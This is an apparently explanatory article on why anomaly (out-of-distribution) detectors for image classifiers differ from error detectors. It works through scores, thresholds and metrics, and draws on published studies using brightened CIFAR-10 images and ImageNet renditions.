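# Correctly classified inputs flagged as anomalies: how anomaly detection differs from error detection in image classifiers

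## What an anomaly flag says and what it leaves open

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. The list normally has no "none of these" option, so the program returns a class for any picture. Engineers who use classifiers in cars, clinics or factories therefore often add an anomaly detector, which scores how unusual an input is for the classifier and flags the input when the score passes a threshold. Researchers mostly call this task out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Inputs from the distribution that produced the training data are in-distribution, and all others are OOD. A flag marks an input as unusual, and the classifier may still have classified it correctly, although users tend to read the flag as a warning of an error. How closely flags correlate with errors varies a great deal from one setting to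 another.

Consider a dog photographed at night under an orange street lamp, and a classifier whose training set holds mostly daylight pictures. The network passes the pixels through a series of layers. The last layer but one produces a few hundred numbers, the features, which summarise the picture. The final layer turns the features into one real number per class, the logits. The softmax function then converts the logits $f_1, \dots, f_K$ into probabilities that add up to one:

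$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_{i} e^{f_i}}$$

The prediction is the class with the highest probability. As an invented example, suppose there are three classes, and a daylight picture of the dog gives logits of 2 for cat, 10 for dog and 1 for truck. Under the street lamp, the same dog gives 1, 6 and 0. Softmax converts these to a 99.95% probability of dog by day and 99.1% by night, so the classifier correctly predicts "dog" both times.

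The detector uses the same network but keeps the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards. One common score, the energy, is about −10 for the daylight picture and −6 for the night picture, where a higher value means a more unusual input. The threshold is −7, so the detector flags the night picture. Both the detector and the classifier are correct, because the picture is unlike the training pictures and the animal in it is a dog.

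For *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024) displayed 2,000 pictures of everyday objects on a screen in a blacked-out room. They photographed the screen repeatedly with the ceiling lamps on or off, varying the camera's sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture, to produce a set of 202,000 images called ImageNet-ES. Three widely used anomaly scores differed clearly between the original pictures and pictures of foreign textures, but for the re-photographed objects they spread over the whole range in between. Lighting and camera settings can therefore affect whether a picture of a familiar object is flagged.

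### Two questions, four combinations

Is the input unusual? Is the prediction wrong? Each question has a yes and a no, and all four pairs of answers occur.

| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Usual input | A dog on a lawn at noon, labelled "dog" | A small fluffy dog on the same lawn, labelled "cat" |
| Unusual input | A dog under an orange street lamp, labelled "dog" | A dog in near darkness, labelled "truck" |

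An anomaly detector works well as an error alarm when nearly all images fall in the top left and bottom right cells. Images in the other two cells cause different problems. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) describe the street-lamp case as the model generalising beyond its data. Rejecting such images discards correct answers and makes the system less available. The fluffy dog is an in-distribution error, so even a perfect anomaly detector would let it through, which makes the system less safe.

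They define the scope of a classifier $f$ as the set of inputs it classifies correctly, $\{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$, where $\Omega(x)$ is the true label. The in-distribution domain depends only on the task and the training data. Switching to a network with a different architecture will therefore probably change the scope, but it won't change the in-distribution domain. Whether an image is unusual relative to the data is thus a separate question from whether a particular classifier gets it wrong.

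Anomaly detectors can misjudge whether an input is unusual. They flag some ordinary photos, such as a dog on a lawn at noon, and miss some unusual ones, such as a dog lit by a lamp. To judge what a flag implies about the prediction, we need to know both how often flagged inputs are unusual and how often unusual inputs are misclassified.

### Covariate shift and new-class shift

How often a classifier labels an unusual input correctly depends on what makes the input unusual. A covariate shift changes how inputs look but leaves the correct label among the known classes. Examples include different weather, a worn sensor, a scanner from another hospital, and a breed of dog missing from the training set. The classifier can still label such inputs correctly, but how often it does has to be measured.

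A new-class shift (many papers say semantic shift) introduces objects that belong to none of the classifier's classes. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, give the example of a classifier whose only classes are "ape" and "bear". An ape of an unfamiliar breed is a covariate shift, and "ape" is still the correct label. A meerkat or a photograph of a house number belongs to a new class, so both labels are wrong, however good the network. Because no new-class image can be classified correctly, flagging one always detects an error.

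Zhu and Zhang (2025) write in *TrustLoRA*, a paper on failure detection, that in practice a system should reject every new-class input and every misclassified input from a known class. It should accept everything else, including covariate-shifted inputs that the classifier gets right. In their driving example, the system should separate correct predictions from incorrect ones on a snowy night, but always give a warning when it encounters a sheep or deer that is missing from the class list. An anomaly score alone does not distinguish a known class in unfamiliar conditions from a new class.

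Researchers disagree about whether covariate-shifted images should count as OOD. *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that some are bad enough for the system to discard, but concedes that the boundary has no universal definition.

### The scores

Two families of score recur throughout the literature. One starts from the logits and the other from the features.

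The simplest logit-based score is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), $\max_k p_k$, the probability that the classifier gives its top class. A low value counts as a sign of trouble. The energy score comes from Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. In its plainest form it is

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{i} e^{f_i(x)}$$

Their example used a network trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. An ordinary CIFAR-10 picture had an MSP of 1.0 and an energy of −11.19, while a picture of a house number had an MSP of 0.99 and an energy of −7.11. Confidence was almost unchanged and energy was much higher, which is nearly the same pattern as for the invented dog above. The scores alone are not enough to tell whether an input is like the dog, which was labeled correctly, or like the house number, for which every available label was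 wrong.

For the Mahalanobis distance, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, average the training features of each class to get a class mean $\mu_c$, and pool the spread around those means into one covariance matrix $\Sigma$. An image with features $z$ then gets the score

$$\min_c \, (z - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z - \mu_c)$$

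The Mahalanobis score is the squared distance from an image's feature vector to the nearest class mean, where differences count more in directions in which training features vary little. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) uses individual training images instead of class means. It rescales every feature vector to length one and measures the distance from the new image to its $k$-th closest training image, with $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10.

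Strictly, neither family of scores measures whether an input belongs to the training distribution. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) point out that logit-based scores reflect uncertainty about which known label to assign, and feature-based scores reflect distance from the training features. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then gave it dogs. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes barely better than chance. The network mislabelled every dog, and many would pass without a flag. A correct flag on an input from a new class therefore means that its label is wrong, but the flag may not appear.

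### The threshold that accepts 95%

A score becomes a flag only when someone picks a threshold. According to Sun and colleagues, the threshold is typically set so that a high fraction of in-distribution data, for example 95%, passes as in-distribution. The designer needs no anomalous images to set it. An early and influential use of this approach is in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), which introduced ODIN, a refinement of MSP.

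A detector set to pass 95% of ordinary images will flag the other 5%, even if no anomalous image ever arrives. If a camera takes 10,000 ordinary pictures a day, the detector will flag about 500 of them.

The 5% is also unrelated to the classifier's error rate. One of the networks that Liang and colleagues used got 4.81% of the CIFAR-10 test images wrong. On 10,000 test images, that makes 481 errors and 500 flags, but nothing in the procedure makes the flags fall on the errors. The same architecture trained on CIFAR-100, a harder set with a hundred classes, got 22.37% wrong. The threshold still yields 500 flags there, but there are 2,237 errors, so the flags could catch at most 22% of them.

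Papers usually report the share of anomalous images accepted at this threshold, called the "false positive rate at 95% true positive rate", or FPR95. The name can mislead because the "positives" are the in-distribution images, so a false positive is an anomalous image accepted as ordinary, which most people would call a miss.

### Counting errors instead of anomalies

The other usual measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of another. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The result depends on which groups are compared. The same score has one AUROC for separating unusual images from usual ones and another for separating wrong predictions from right ones, and a paper may report only one.

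Two simpler figures better measure how well flags identify the classifier's errors. Error precision is the share of flagged inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and error recall is the share of the classifier's errors that are flagged.

In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 images are ordinary and 200 show known objects in odd light. The classifier gets 5% of the ordinary images wrong and 20% of the oddly lit ones. The detector flags the conventional 5% of the ordinary images and a respectable 80% of the oddly lit ones. Within each group, it is equally likely to flag right and wrong predictions.

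| | Prediction right | Prediction wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 166 | 34 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 754 | 46 | 800 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

Of the 200 flagged images, 34 are misclassified, so error precision is 17%. There are 80 errors in total, so error recall is 42.5%. The flag is informative, since the error rate over all images is only 8%, but 83% of flagged predictions are correct and more than half of the errors are not flagged. If flagged images score 1 and the rest 0, with ties counting half, the AUROC is 87.5% for distinguishing odd light from ordinary light and about 62% for distinguishing wrong predictions from right ones.

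If the 200 oddly lit images are replaced with 200 pictures of objects outside the class list, and every anomaly score stays the same, the detector raises the same number of flags and keeps its 87.5%. The classifier gets all 200 new images wrong, so error precision rises to 81% (162 of 200) and error recall to 67.5% (162 of 240). The same detector's flags now mean something quite different because the mix of images has changed.

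A detector with a good AUROC can also raise too many false alarms to be usable. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) audited detectors of unusual events in surveillance video, a related task in which the detector doesn't monitor a classifier. Even when training and test footage came from the same dataset, a threshold that caught 90% of anomalous frames gave a median of 26,406 false alarms per hour at ten frames a second, or 36,000 frames an hour.

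### How the two tasks came to share a name and a score

In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) described detecting misclassified inputs and detecting out-of-distribution inputs as separate but related problems, and tested one score, MSP, on both. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with the term "out-of-distribution detection". For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the AUROC was 93% for separating right from wrong predictions and 95% for separating CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes in another dataset. These similar results may explain why readers came to treat the two problems as one.

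Yet the same paper gives a clear example of the difference between anomalies and errors, in speech instead of images. The authors trained a network to recognise the speech sound in each short frame of a recording, and trained a separate module to tell clean from noisy input. Over a range of background noises and a foreign-language set, the module's average AUROC was 97%, against 80% for MSP. But the network's error rate barely rose, from 29.69% on the clean test set to an average of 30.43% on the distorted examples. A flag from that module would therefore be very good evidence that a recording was noisy, but almost no evidence that the network had made a mistake. The authors attribute MSP's lower AUROC to how little the network's accuracy fell.

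Later work mostly tried to improve the detection of out-of-distribution (OOD) data. Jaeger and colleagues complain that most OOD papers with a defined classification task, including those that introduced ODIN and the Mahalanobis score, say their main purpose is to catch the classifier's failures but measure how well a score separates one dataset from another. On such a test, a detector scores better for accepting an in-distribution image even when the classifier gets it wrong. They would rather measure how the error rate among accepted predictions changes with the share accepted.

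An assumption about averages links the goal to the measurement. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with vision-based aircraft landing, gives the usual rationale that networks tend to perform well on data like their training data and worse on other data. This is often true across large groups of images, but a particular flagged image may still be classified correctly, as most of those in the table above are.

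Practice in 2026 is mixed. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still reports AUROC and FPR95, and its covariate-shift tests include ImageNet-ES, which contains photographs taken under varied lighting and camera settings. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) find that most earlier work treats anomaly detection and failure prediction separately, and they propose evaluating them together. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, describes a move towards failure detection in which researchers label misclassified samples "OOD" and correctly classified ones "in-distribution". Under that definition, the street-lamp dog is in-distribution and the fluffy dog on the lawn is OOD, so a detection rate means little unless the reader knows which definition the paper used.

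## Brightened CIFAR-10 photographs: a perfect OOD detector that rejects correct predictions

A classifier can still label an unusual input correctly. Guérin and colleagues measured how often this happens by brightening the CIFAR-10 test photographs and classifying them with a ResNet-34, a widely used 34-layer network. Accuracy was 93.7% on the unchanged photographs (brightness factor 1), 80.4% at factor 2, 55.2% at factor 3 and 37.9% at factor 4.

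Brightening is a covariate shift because a brightened photograph of a cat still shows a cat. Accuracy drops by about 13, 25 and 17 percentage points from one brightness factor to the next, with no obvious point at which the photographs become out-of-distribution (OOD). If factor 2 counts as OOD, a perfect detector must reject every photograph at that factor, although the network classifies four in five of them correctly. Counting factor 2 as in-distribution would instead require the detector to accept them all, even though the error rate is three times the original.

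Guérin and colleagues consider several ways of setting the boundary and find problems with each. A geometric criterion would count a new image as in-distribution if it lies between the training images, inside their convex hull. But Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun showed in 2021 that with data as high-dimensional as images this almost never happens, even for ordinary test photographs, so only the training images themselves would be safely in-distribution. Another option is human judgement. Wang and colleagues had two annotators label candidate images for an ImageNet test and kept those that both called OOD, but images that are hard for people to classify may not be hard for a network.

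It would be less ambiguous to call a set of images OOD when the classifier's accuracy on it falls below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 75%, for example, factor 2 is in-distribution and factor 3 is OOD. However, this definition applies only to whole sets of images, depends on the classifier, and still requires someone to choose the threshold. New classes are easier, because a dinosaur is OOD for CIFAR-10 under any definition. But heavy corruption can make it unclear whether an image still belongs to a known class. The paper asks whether one dog photograph at factor 4 should still be labelled "dog".

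### What a perfect detector would do

Suppose everyone agreed on the boundary of the in-distribution domain $D_{\text{ID}}$. A perfect OOD detector would flag every input outside $D_{\text{ID}}$. A perfect error detector would instead flag every input outside $D_f$, the scope of the classifier $f$, which is the set of inputs that $f$ labels correctly. Guérin and colleagues call this second task out-of-model-scope detection.

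These detectors disagree about any input that is in only one of the two sets. In the paper's sample pictures, the network still classifies a cat correctly at brightness factor 4, so that picture is inside $D_f$. Most people would place it outside $D_{\text{ID}}$, however, so the perfect OOD detector rejects it. The same detector accepts a frog at its original brightness, which is inside $D_{\text{ID}}$, even though the network misclassifies it.

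(The term has since acquired another meaning. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), an input is out of model scope when the network's internal representation lacks the features that its output layer relies on. That test does not refer to whether the prediction is correct.)

How often the disagreements arise depends on the error rate on ordinary images, $e_{\text{in}}$, the error rate on unusual images, $e_{\text{out}}$, and the share $q$ of unusual images in the stream. For a perfect OOD detector,

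$$\text{error precision} = e_{\text{out}}, \qquad \text{error recall} = \frac{q\,e_{\text{out}}}{q\,e_{\text{out}} + (1-q)\,e_{\text{in}}}$$

We calculated the counts below from the error rates implied by the brightness accuracies. The counts do not appear in the paper. They assume 10,000 original photographs, 10,000 brightened ones, and a detector that flags exactly the brightened ones.

| Brightness factor | Correct predictions rejected | Errors flagged | Errors missed | Error precision | Error recall |
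|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,040 | 1,960 | 630 | 19.6% | 75.7% |
| 3 | 5,520 | 4,480 | 630 | 44.8% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 3,790 | 6,210 | 630 | 62.1% | 90.8% |

The detector's AUROC for OOD detection is 100% in every row. When the same flags are used to separate wrong predictions from right ones, its AUROC is about 65% at factor 2 and 81% at factor 4. The 630 missed errors are the network's mistakes on the original photographs, so better OOD detection would not catch any of them.

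The recall figures also depend on the even mix, which would be rare in ordinary camera use. If only 1,000 of the 20,000 photographs are brightened to factor 2, the detector flags 196 errors and misses 1,197, so error recall falls from 76% to 14%. Error precision stays at 19.6%. A classifier that was more accurate on brightened photographs would lower precision, because fewer of the flagged predictions would be wrong.

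### Twenty-seven sets of unusual images

Guérin and colleagues tested more than brightness changes in their main experiment. They paired each of three in-distribution datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers) with nine sets of unusual images. Three sets came from datasets with other classes, three were produced by covariate shifts (brightness at factor 3, blur and pixelation), and three by adversarial attacks, which alter an image slightly to make the network fail. Testing these 27 pairings with two architectures, DenseNet and ResNet, gave 54 scenarios.

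The researchers knew which set each image came from, so without building a perfect detector, they could list the images it would flag and count how many of the predictions on those images were wrong.

For new classes, a perfect detector's error precision is always 100%, but its median error recall over the 18 new-class scenarios was below 93%. In most of these scenarios, it therefore accepted more than 7% of the network's errors, all of them on ordinary test images.

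The classifiers' accuracy explains most of this. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from the same group, reports test accuracies of 92–93% on CIFAR-10, 88–89% on SVHN and 73% on CIFAR-100 for networks with the same published weights. If ordinary and new-class images are equally numerous, the formula above gives a recall of about 93%, 90% and 79% respectively. The detector is perfect in all three cases, so recall differs only because the classifiers make different numbers of mistakes on ordinary images. If only one image in twenty came from a new class, recall would be about 43% for a classifier that is 93% accurate and 16% for one that is 73% accurate.

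Under covariate shifts and attacks, the perfect detector missed a larger share of the errors. Its error precision also fell well short of 100%, because the networks still labelled many of the altered images correctly. An attack with default settings sometimes fails, leaving an unusual image that the network classifies correctly.

### Six detectors ranked twice

An OOD test might still be useful if the detector that scores best on it is also the best at catching errors. Guérin and colleagues checked this with six detectors: MSP, the energy score, each of those two combined with ReAct, the Mahalanobis distance, and a box-shaped monitor called Outside-the-Box. ReAct clips the network's largest activations before computing the score. For each pair of detectors, they used a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a statistical test on paired results, to see whether one did consistently better across the 54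 scenarios. They did this once for detecting unusual images and once for detecting errors.

The rankings for detecting errors and unusual images differed: Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall for errors, but not for unusual images. The advantage of adding ReAct was also easiest to see in the error results. A team choosing a monitor from OOD results alone could therefore pick the wrong one, although the tests show only which detector is consistently better, not by how much.

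The five detectors other than Outside-the-Box need a threshold, and the researchers gave each the one with the best F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. An operator, however, has to set the threshold before knowing what will go wrong. Dang and colleagues studied this problem, treating wrong predictions as what the detectors should flag. They tuned thresholds on one set of images and tested them on another, for four detectors, the same three datasets and two architectures, and nine threats.

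Thresholds worked significantly better when the tuning set contained examples of the same threat that appeared in the test. Adding other unusual images to the tuning set did not make up for missing examples. When the threat was unknown, it was better to tune on ordinary images alone and maximise the geometric mean of the share of errors rejected and the share of correct predictions accepted. On balanced measures, this method also beat the conventional threshold that accepts 95%.

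They looked closely at one case, the Mahalanobis distance on CIFAR-10 under an adversarial attack. Some of the extra images were far from the training data but classified correctly, while others looked almost ordinary but were misclassified. The scores of right and wrong predictions therefore spread out and overlapped, so the threshold chosen before deployment was too high or too low, depending on the measure used to choose it.

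### Boxes around the training features

*Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) introduced the box-shaped monitor. To build it, the engineer runs the training images through the network and records the features at a chosen layer, usually one close to the output. An algorithm sorts each class's feature vectors into clusters and encloses each cluster in the smallest box that contains it, storing only the lowest and highest value of each feature. When a new image arrives, the network predicts a class, and the monitor flags the image if its features fall outside all of that class's boxes.

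The paper illustrates this with a toy two-feature network. Five training examples of one class give the vectors (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39), so the box runs from 0 to 0.04 for the first feature and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. A new input assigned to this class passes if its features are (0.03, 0.35), but one with features (0.03, 0.42) is flagged whether or not the class is correct.

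Henzinger and colleagues prove that flags would always be genuine if the boxes had been fitted to so much data that no further input from a known class could enlarge them. They imitated this condition by also fitting the boxes to the test images of the known classes. False warnings disappeared, and the detection of new classes often barely changed, but this required access to the same images on which the monitor would be tested. A street-lamp dog whose features lie outside the boxes shows that the condition has not yet been met.

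Because a box depends only on extreme values, a single odd training image can enlarge it greatly. Suppose we add to the toy example a sixth training image of the class, with features (0.45, 0.50), close to those of the other class, and that the network mislabels it. Including this image makes the box's area more than twenty times larger. Inputs that the network wrongly assigns to this class can now fall inside the box and pass.

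The ResNet-34 in the brightness example misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images, but when Guérin and colleagues plotted the features in two dimensions, many of these images lay far from the rest of their class. They argue that a monitor meant to catch errors should not use known errors to learn what a normal input looks like. To test this, they fitted a simple version of Outside-the-Box, without the clustering, once to all the training images and once to only the correctly classified ones.

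Dropping the misclassified images raised average error recall over the 54 scenarios from 0.75 to 0.77. Average error precision was 0.68 both times, though it was very slightly worse in the paired test. Both differences were statistically significant. The gain is small, but dropping the images takes almost no extra work and leaves the classifier unchanged. Henzinger and colleagues had already excluded misclassified images from their boxes, and noted in a footnote that this seemed to reduce the number of misses.

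Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021), in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes*, used the misclassified images instead of discarding them. Their monitor has one set of boxes for correct decisions and another for incorrect ones. It accepts an input that falls only in the "correct" boxes, returns "uncertain" if it falls in both kinds, and rejects everything else. A large overlap between the two sets means that the network does not separate its correct decisions from its incorrect ones at that layer.

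The more recent *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) replaces the box monitor's yes-or-no flag with a score, such as the number of features that fall outside the nearest box. With that score, a CIFAR-10 classifier reached an AUROC of 94.5% against sets such as handwritten digits, textures and scenes, and 90.7% against more similar images. These figures measure how well the score separates one dataset from another. Yahiaoui and colleagues, too, mention that misclassified training images can be left out, but they do so to improve OOD detection, and their results don't show how many classifier errors the boxes would catch.

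### Is OOD detection only a proxy?

Guérin and colleagues argue that the real task of a monitor is to reject wrong predictions. In their view, OOD detection arose as a stand-in for this task, from the belief that a network learns only what its training data contain. A stand-in makes sense when the real quantity is hard to measure, but errors on labelled test sets are easy to find by comparing predictions with labels. They therefore conclude that researchers should count errors directly.

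The results on brightened CIFAR-10 photographs support the view that OOD detection is a poor stand-in for error detection when known classes appear in altered conditions. A perfect OOD detector had an error precision of 20% or 62%, depending only on the brightness setting. OOD detection is a much better stand-in when the images come from new classes, because a perfect detector then misses only the classifier's mistakes on ordinary images.

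Counting errors requires labels, which a deployed system lacks. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which shares several authors with the earlier work, calls the model scope a purely theoretical notion because knowing it would require the true label of every possible input. An error count on a test set covers only the errors that someone thought to include, and the threshold results of Dang and colleagues suggest that it may not carry over to an unforeseen threat.

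The same 2026 paper compared the two approaches on a network that locates the runway in images of a landing. This is object detection rather than classification, and a prediction counts as wrong if the network misses the runway or marks one where there is none. One monitor used only the image, and flagged it if its brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edges was extreme for the training set. The other was a box monitor fitted to the features of correct detections. The percentages below are derived from the paper's published results.

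| Test images | Predictions wrong | Image monitor: error precision / recall | Box monitor: error precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test set | 20% | 21% / 20% | 38% / 20% |
| Slightly brightened | 28% | 29% / 85% | 44% / 23% |
| Moderately brightened | 45% | 45% / 99% | 59% / 28% |
| Strongly brightened | 61% | 61% / 100% | 68% / 34% |

The image monitor caught nearly all errors on the brighter images, but it did so by flagging 81% of the slightly brightened images and all of the strongly brightened ones. Within any one set, a flagged image was hardly more likely to be misclassified than an image picked at random. The images that the box monitor flagged were misclassified more often, but it missed about two thirds or more of the errors in every row.

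The image monitor's flags do help predict errors in an even mix of standard test images and strongly brightened ones, where 54% of flagged predictions are wrong, compared with 40% of all predictions. The monitor detects the conditions in which the network makes more mistakes, but it cannot identify which images in those conditions the network misclassifies.

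## Sketches and renditions of ImageNet objects: the same image, different classifiers

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, tested different classifiers on the same sets of unusual images. Their in-distribution data came from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The unusual images came from four other sets, which are all covariate shifts because every object in them belongs to one of the ImageNet classes.

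ImageNetV2 repeats ImageNet's collection procedure about a decade later, so its photographs differ only slightly from the originals. ImageNet-Sketch has 50,000 drawings, 50 per class. ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions of 200 of the classes, including cartoons, embroidery, tattoos and toys. ImageNet-A has 7,500 unaltered photographs, also from 200 classes, selected because a ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, misclassified them with high confidence.

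Averly and Chao label each test image by what the deployed classifier $f$ does with it. An image $x$ with true class $y$ gets the label

$$z = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } f(x) = y \\ -1 & \text{if } f(x) \neq y \end{cases}$$

and a detector should accept the +1 images and reject the rest, which is the target that Guérin and colleagues call out-of-model-scope detection. A cartoon of a goldfish may be −1 for one network and +1 for another, so Averly and Chao call the task model-specific OOD detection.

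The classifiers included a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs and several versions of CLIP, a network trained on pictures paired with text from the web. CLIP picks the class name whose text features are most similar to the image's features, and these versions had no extra training on ImageNet. ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/14 are CLIP models with a newer architecture.

| Accuracy | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
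|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 72.4% | 24.1% | 36.2% | 0.0% |
| CLIP-ResNet-50 | 59.5% | 35.5% | 60.6% | 22.8% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.8% | 48.2% | 77.6% | 50.1% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.8% | 59.6% | 87.7% | 70.7% |

Out of 1,000 renditions from ImageNet-R, a system that rejects every shifted image discards 362 correct predictions if the classifier is ResNet-50, 606 if it is CLIP-ResNet-50 and 877 if it is ViT-L/14. On ImageNet-A, it discards 0, 228 and 707 per 1,000, respectively. ResNet-50's zero is a result of how the dataset was built. A system that accepts every image lets through 638, 394 and 123 errors per 1,000 on ImageNet-R for the same three classifiers.

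### Reject them all, accept them all, or go by correctness

Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Generalized ODIN*, treat a familiar object in an unfamiliar form as something to detect, just like a new object. A classifier that assumes a closed world returns a class in both cases, so it gives no warning when it fails. They add that a model generally can't tell the two cases apart, so they estimate only whether the input came from the training distribution.

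The paper tested its DeConf-C score on DomainNet, which has 345 classes in several styles. Photographs of 173 classes were in-distribution, and sketches of those same classes counted as OOD. The score separated these sketches from the photographs with an AUROC of 84.5%, compared with only 69.8% for photographs of new classes. Flagging a sketch counted as a success whether or not the classifier had labelled it correctly. The paper describes this more mildly, as rejecting a "low confidence prediction" on shifted images.

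There are good practical reasons for this policy. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that its supporters hold that covariate shift usually causes a significant drop in performance. ResNet-50's accuracy, for example, drops from 76.1% on ordinary ImageNet photographs to 24.1% on sketches. An operator who meets a new kind of shift also has no labels for it yet, and so can't know whether the accuracy will be 24% or 88%.

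Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) take the opposite view in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They argue that machine learning aims to generalise beyond the training distribution, and that a detector that flags every change of appearance works against that aim. In one of their benchmarks, a system trained to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one source is also given X-rays from other hospitals, and it should still work on those. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a widely used benchmark, also treats a blurry image of a dog as in-distribution, because the classifier should recognise it as a dog.

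A detector for this setting has to ignore style and respond to content. Yang, Zhou and Liu try to separate the two by modelling the probability of an image's high-level features, $p(x)$, and the probability of simple statistics from the network's first layer, $p(x_n)$, which mostly capture style. Their score is

$$\log \frac{p(x)}{p(x_n)}$$

Assuming that style and content are independent, the division cancels the style and leaves the content. But the authors acknowledge that separating the two kinds of feature is an open problem.

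Standard anomaly scores do badly at separating renditions of known objects from photographs of unknown ones. For *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) collected 31,807 pictures from 637 new classes, chosen to resemble ImageNet photographs in everything except the object. They then tested how well nine detectors separated these from ImageNet-R renditions, which they counted as in-distribution. Averaged over 13 networks, the AUROC was 48.0% for MSP, 38.9% for energy and 37.8% for the Mahalanobis distance. Values below 50% mean that the scores tended to rank the renditions as more anomalous than the new classes. When they instead counted misclassified renditions as failures along with the new classes, the same three scores reached 76.1%, 66.4% and 58.4%.

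In one example, zooming in on an ostrich in a photograph was enough to make the image score as much less normal. A ResNet-50 classified the photograph correctly both times, with confidence near 100% before the zoom and 98% after. Under ViM, a score that combines features and logits, the original was more normal than 99% of the new-class images, but the zoomed-in version was more normal than only 61.6% of them.

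More recent detectors still have this difficulty. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that the AUROC of CLIP-based detectors falls by more than 20% when corrupted photographs replace ordinary ones as the in-distribution data. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026), which tests detectors under corruption, MSP averages 61.70%, while ViM averages 21.04%, which is far worse than guessing. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still reports full-spectrum results, so the accept-all convention remains in use.

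Averly and Chao regard both conventions as special cases of their own. Rejecting all covariate-shifted images would be right if the classifier were always correct on ordinary images and always wrong on shifted ones, and accepting them all would be right if it were always correct on both. ImageNet-A was built so that ResNet-50 gets every image wrong. No model in the table is always correct on both ordinary and shifted images, though ViT-L/14 on ImageNet-R comes closest.

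Correctness seems clearly the best of the three rules for scoring detectors, because it penalizes both kinds of mistake. However, an operator can't use it to decide what to do with an unlabelled image, and a blanket policy can still be reasonable. With ResNet-50, rejecting all renditions is better than accepting them all if accepting an error is more than 0.57 times as bad as discarding a correct answer (362 divided by 638). With ViT-L/14, accepting an error would have to be about seven times as bad. Upgrading the classifier can therefore make a sensible policy wasteful.

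### Why the more robust CLIP models raise fewer flags

Averly and Chao also tested MSP as the rejection method, with the usual threshold that accepts 95% of ordinary photographs. The counts below are per 1,000 ImageNet-R renditions. The last column follows from the others, since a detector can't catch more errors than the number of images it flags.

| Classifier | Flagged | Misclassified | Highest possible error recall |
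|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 284 | 638 | 45% |
| CLIP-ResNet-50 | 77 | 394 | 20% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 59 | 224 | 26% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 39 | 123 | 32% |

A network that recognises a painted goldfish about as readily as a photographed one gives both a similar top probability. If renditions and photographs had identical scores, the detector would flag 5% of each. ViT-L/14 flags 3.9% of the renditions, so its flags no longer identify these images as unusual. This is a failure of anomaly detection, but it is mostly what a user would want, because 87.7% of the predictions are correct.

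A classifier can flag few images and still make many errors. CLIP-ResNet-50 misclassifies 39% of the renditions but flags under 8% of them as anomalies. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs is only 59.8%, so it probably gives many of those low top probabilities too, which would lower the threshold for flagging.

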